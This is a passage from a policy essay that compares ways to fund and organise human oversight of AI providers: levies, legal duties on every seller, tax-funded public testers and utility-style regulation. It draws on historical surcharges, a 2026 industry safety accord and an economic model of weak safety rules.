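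Competition ended the gas surcharge. Pipeline companies joined the Gas Research Institute voluntarily, and from 1978 the federal energy regulator let them add its charge to their regulated prices. The charge was well under 1% of what a household paid for gas. But in the 1990s pipelines began to compete for customers, and a company that collected the surcharge could lose business to one that did not. In 1998 the regulator approved a plan to phase out the surcharge. Competition would probably also end an AI levy that companies could leave.

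The Nuclear Waste Fund kept its income for three decades but failed to turn it into the service that nuclear plant owners were paying for. Under a 1982 law, the owners paid a fee and the Department of Energy promised to start taking their used fuel in 1998. The department never took it because the government could not agree to build a permanent store, and in 2010 the government tried to abandon the site it had chosen in Nevada. Congress also had to vote before any money could leave the fund. In 2013 a federal appeals court told the department to stop charging for a service it had no plan to provide, and collection ended the following May. With interest, the fund has since grown to more than $40 billion. Taxpayers have separately paid the plants' owners over $10 billion in damages for the department's failure to take the fuel.

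An AI levy could suffer from both a shrinking base and unspent money. A charge on subscriptions would lose revenue as customers moved to models they ran themselves, much as callers moved away from taxed calls. A percentage levy would also collect less from cheaper models. At 5%, a million tokens of Claude Opus would bring in $1 and a million tokens of Kimi K3.1 Pro 50 cents, though Kimi may need as much checking. A charge on computing power would treat the two more equally and be harder to escape, because most customers have to rent the machines.

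A levy is also better suited to work a separate body can do, such as testing a model before release or investigating an accident, than to approving code every day. The people who approve code have to work inside the provider, under its managers. The body could reimburse the provider for their wages, but it would then have to judge the provider's bills, as a utility commission does.

### A duty on every seller

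A government can avoid handling the money by ordering each company to do the oversight and pay for it. As with a licence or a charter, rivals then cannot undercut a careful company by skipping the work, and no commission has to approve the expense.

The nearest thing to this in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

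1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for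 finishing their work.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The terms set out in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) include no funding and no way to recover the cost. A company can raise its prices to pay the auditors, but its customers can then leave for a seller that did not sign. Amazon, which makes Ergo, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, are not among the six signatories.

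The terms also let each company decide how much to spend. An auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, so a provider with ten reviewers could pass as easily as one with a thousand. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. California's regulator saw this danger in 1979, when it refused to make Western Electric pay for the inspectors who approved its equipment.

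A binding version would need penalties large enough to outweigh the savings from noncompliance. Suppose a provider could save $150 million a year by skipping required review and had a 10% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion to make skipping the review unprofitable on average. Even the largest fine an AI company could afford might not deter it if it expected to be caught only after a disaster.

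### How a weak rule can backfire

It also matters which companies have the duty. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a medical chatbot. The developer brings the model to a safety level x. The specialist raises it to y, and the two share revenue that grows with y. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, and the model's other constants are set to 1, their profits are

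developer: ½y − x²

specialist: ½y − (y − x)²

Without regulation, each adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Each stops after adding 0.25, which brings the product to 0.5. The table shows the results under several rules.

| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
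| The specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| The specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| The developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak rule in the second row makes the product less safe. The developer knows that the specialist now has to reach 0.49, so it stops investing and leaves the specialist to do all the work. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this simple version of their model, some weak rule on the specialist alone will make the product less safe whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They found the same effect in computer simulations in which the companies also invested in performance, when the required level was just below what the companies would have reached anyway.

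Both strict rules in the last two rows double the final safety, but the developer takes all the profit when the rule covers only the specialist, while both earn more than they did without regulation when it covers both. They could not have reached this result with a simple promise, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75, leaving the developer a profit of only 0.125. A rule that binds the specialist makes investing worthwhile for the developer.

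The model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, that companies always obey the rule or leave the market, and that the developer has no rivals. The last two assumptions favor regulation. The first is much more realistic for errors that annoy customers than for attacks on strangers' computers. If safety for outsiders brings in no revenue, neither company provides any without a rule, so a weak rule has no safety to reduce. The warning about weak rules therefore applies mainly to the kinds of safety that companies already pay for.

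The result is a reason not to place the whole duty of human oversight on the hospitals and banks that use AI. A provider that knew its customers had to employ reviewers might dismiss some of its own. Tsoy's model also supports this conclusion, because in it a minimum standard for the provider never lowered total investment.

### Public staff paid from taxes

The government could also do the oversight itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release and studies their security. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

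CAISI's budget has been tiny by the industry's standards. For 2024, Congress gave CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million, enough to pay 50 of the hypothetical AI provider's 8,500 reviewers for a year. Britain started its own institute in 2023 with £100 million, which would pay well under a tenth of those reviewers for a year.

A small institute can still be useful, because testing a model costs about the same however many people use it. Public testers also have no product to sell and no client to please. But they cannot approve every change to a company's code, and they see only what the company shows them unless a law gives them more access. CAISI works with developers by agreement, so a company that disliked its findings might be slower to share its next model.

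Funding oversight through taxes hardly changes the price of AI and gives no seller an advantage. But money voted every year is easy to lose, as Brooks and colleagues argued. The Nuclear Waste Fund shows that even money set aside for a purpose may stay unspent if Congress has to release it. An AI institute would also have to compete for staff with companies that can pay several times a government salary.

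### How much would be worth spending

All these sums are small compared with what some economists think the danger from AI would justify spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, this could justify spending about 5% of national output every year.

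As a check, Jones looks at the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output, through reduced activity, to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

The 5% figure assumes that the spending removes all of the risk. If it removed only a tenth, the same arithmetic would justify 0.5% a year. Jones's fuller model allows for uncertainty about how well the spending works, and in most of the cases it covers, spending at least 1% of output a year is worthwhile. That result places no value on future generations. The figure would be higher if they were counted, and lower if the risk were much smaller or if money could not reduce it.

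One per cent of American output is roughly $300 billion a year. That is about four and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so no oversight charge on a single provider's customers could raise it. It would pay for 1.5 million reviewers at $200,000 each, and nobody knows where to find that many qualified people. Jones's estimate covers every way of reducing the risk, including technical research, and does not show that human review is a good one.

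The same method gives a more useful test for a modest budget. The invented provider's yearly review costs about $5 for each US resident, or $100 over twenty years. If a life is valued at $10 million, the review is worth paying for if it lowers each resident's risk of death over that time by one in 100,000. Someone who puts the risk of death from AI at 1% would only have to believe that the reviewers remove a thousandth of it. If the risk were one in a million, even removing all of it would not justify the spending, though the reviewers might still be worth the money for preventing ordinary accidents.

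### The alternatives compared with a utility

The table applies four tests to the utility model and its three alternatives.

| Test | Utility monopoly | Levy and separate body | Duty on every seller | Public body paid from taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the firm gain by cutting oversight? | Yes, between rate cases, unless a balancing account returns the money | Not from the levy, but it may cut its own staff | Yes, unless an inspector catches it | Not from the public budget, but it may cut its own staff |
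| Who decides how much is spent? | A commission, after the company proposes a budget | The legislature or the body that sets the rate | Each company, above any legal minimum | The legislature, usually every year |
| Does the funding survive new entrants? | Only if the law keeps them out | Yes, if their sales count | Yes, if the duty covers them | Yes |
| Does it reach foreign and open-weight models? | Only through a ban on using them | At domestic cloud companies | At domestic cloud companies | It can test them but not watch their use |

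A levy or a tax best addresses the provider's incentive to cut oversight spending, because the provider never holds the money. But in Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer did less safety work when it knew that someone else would have to make the product safe. A provider might likewise do less if public evaluators were going to test its models anyway, so their work would replace some of its oversight instead of adding to it. A legal minimum for the provider's own oversight staff would limit this, so a levy or a public body would probably work better alongside such a requirement than in place of one.

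The utility model has an advantage in who decides the amount, because a commission can fit the budget to a particular company at each rate case. A levy raises whatever its formula yields, as the telephone fund's shrinking base shows, and a legislature may vote $10 million one year and nothing the next. Under a legal duty, the legal minimum largely determines how much companies spend, and a regulator has to describe good oversight precisely enough for a court to enforce. Companies would have a reason to meet that description as cheaply as possible.

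Under these alternatives, new entrants would add to the money for oversight instead of reducing it. A levy takes the same share of revenue from every company, but a duty to test models costs a small company about as much as a large one. If testing costs $20 million, that is 20% of revenue for a company that sells $100 million a year and 0.2% for one that sells $10 billion. A strict duty could therefore reduce competition without forbidding it. The government could exempt small companies, though they might then undercut the rest, or it could pay for their tests with a levy on all sellers.

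Foreign and open-weight models remain difficult for all four. A levy or a duty could reach a domestic cloud company that runs Kimi for its customers, without banning the model, because the company has revenue to tax and staff to instruct. This is a practical advantage over a franchise, which has to turn those customers away. But neither a levy nor a duty closes the other routes round a franchise, such as private use of the weights. A public institute can at least download the weights and test them without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. If it found that a model could help someone attack a power grid, it could warn the grid's operators.
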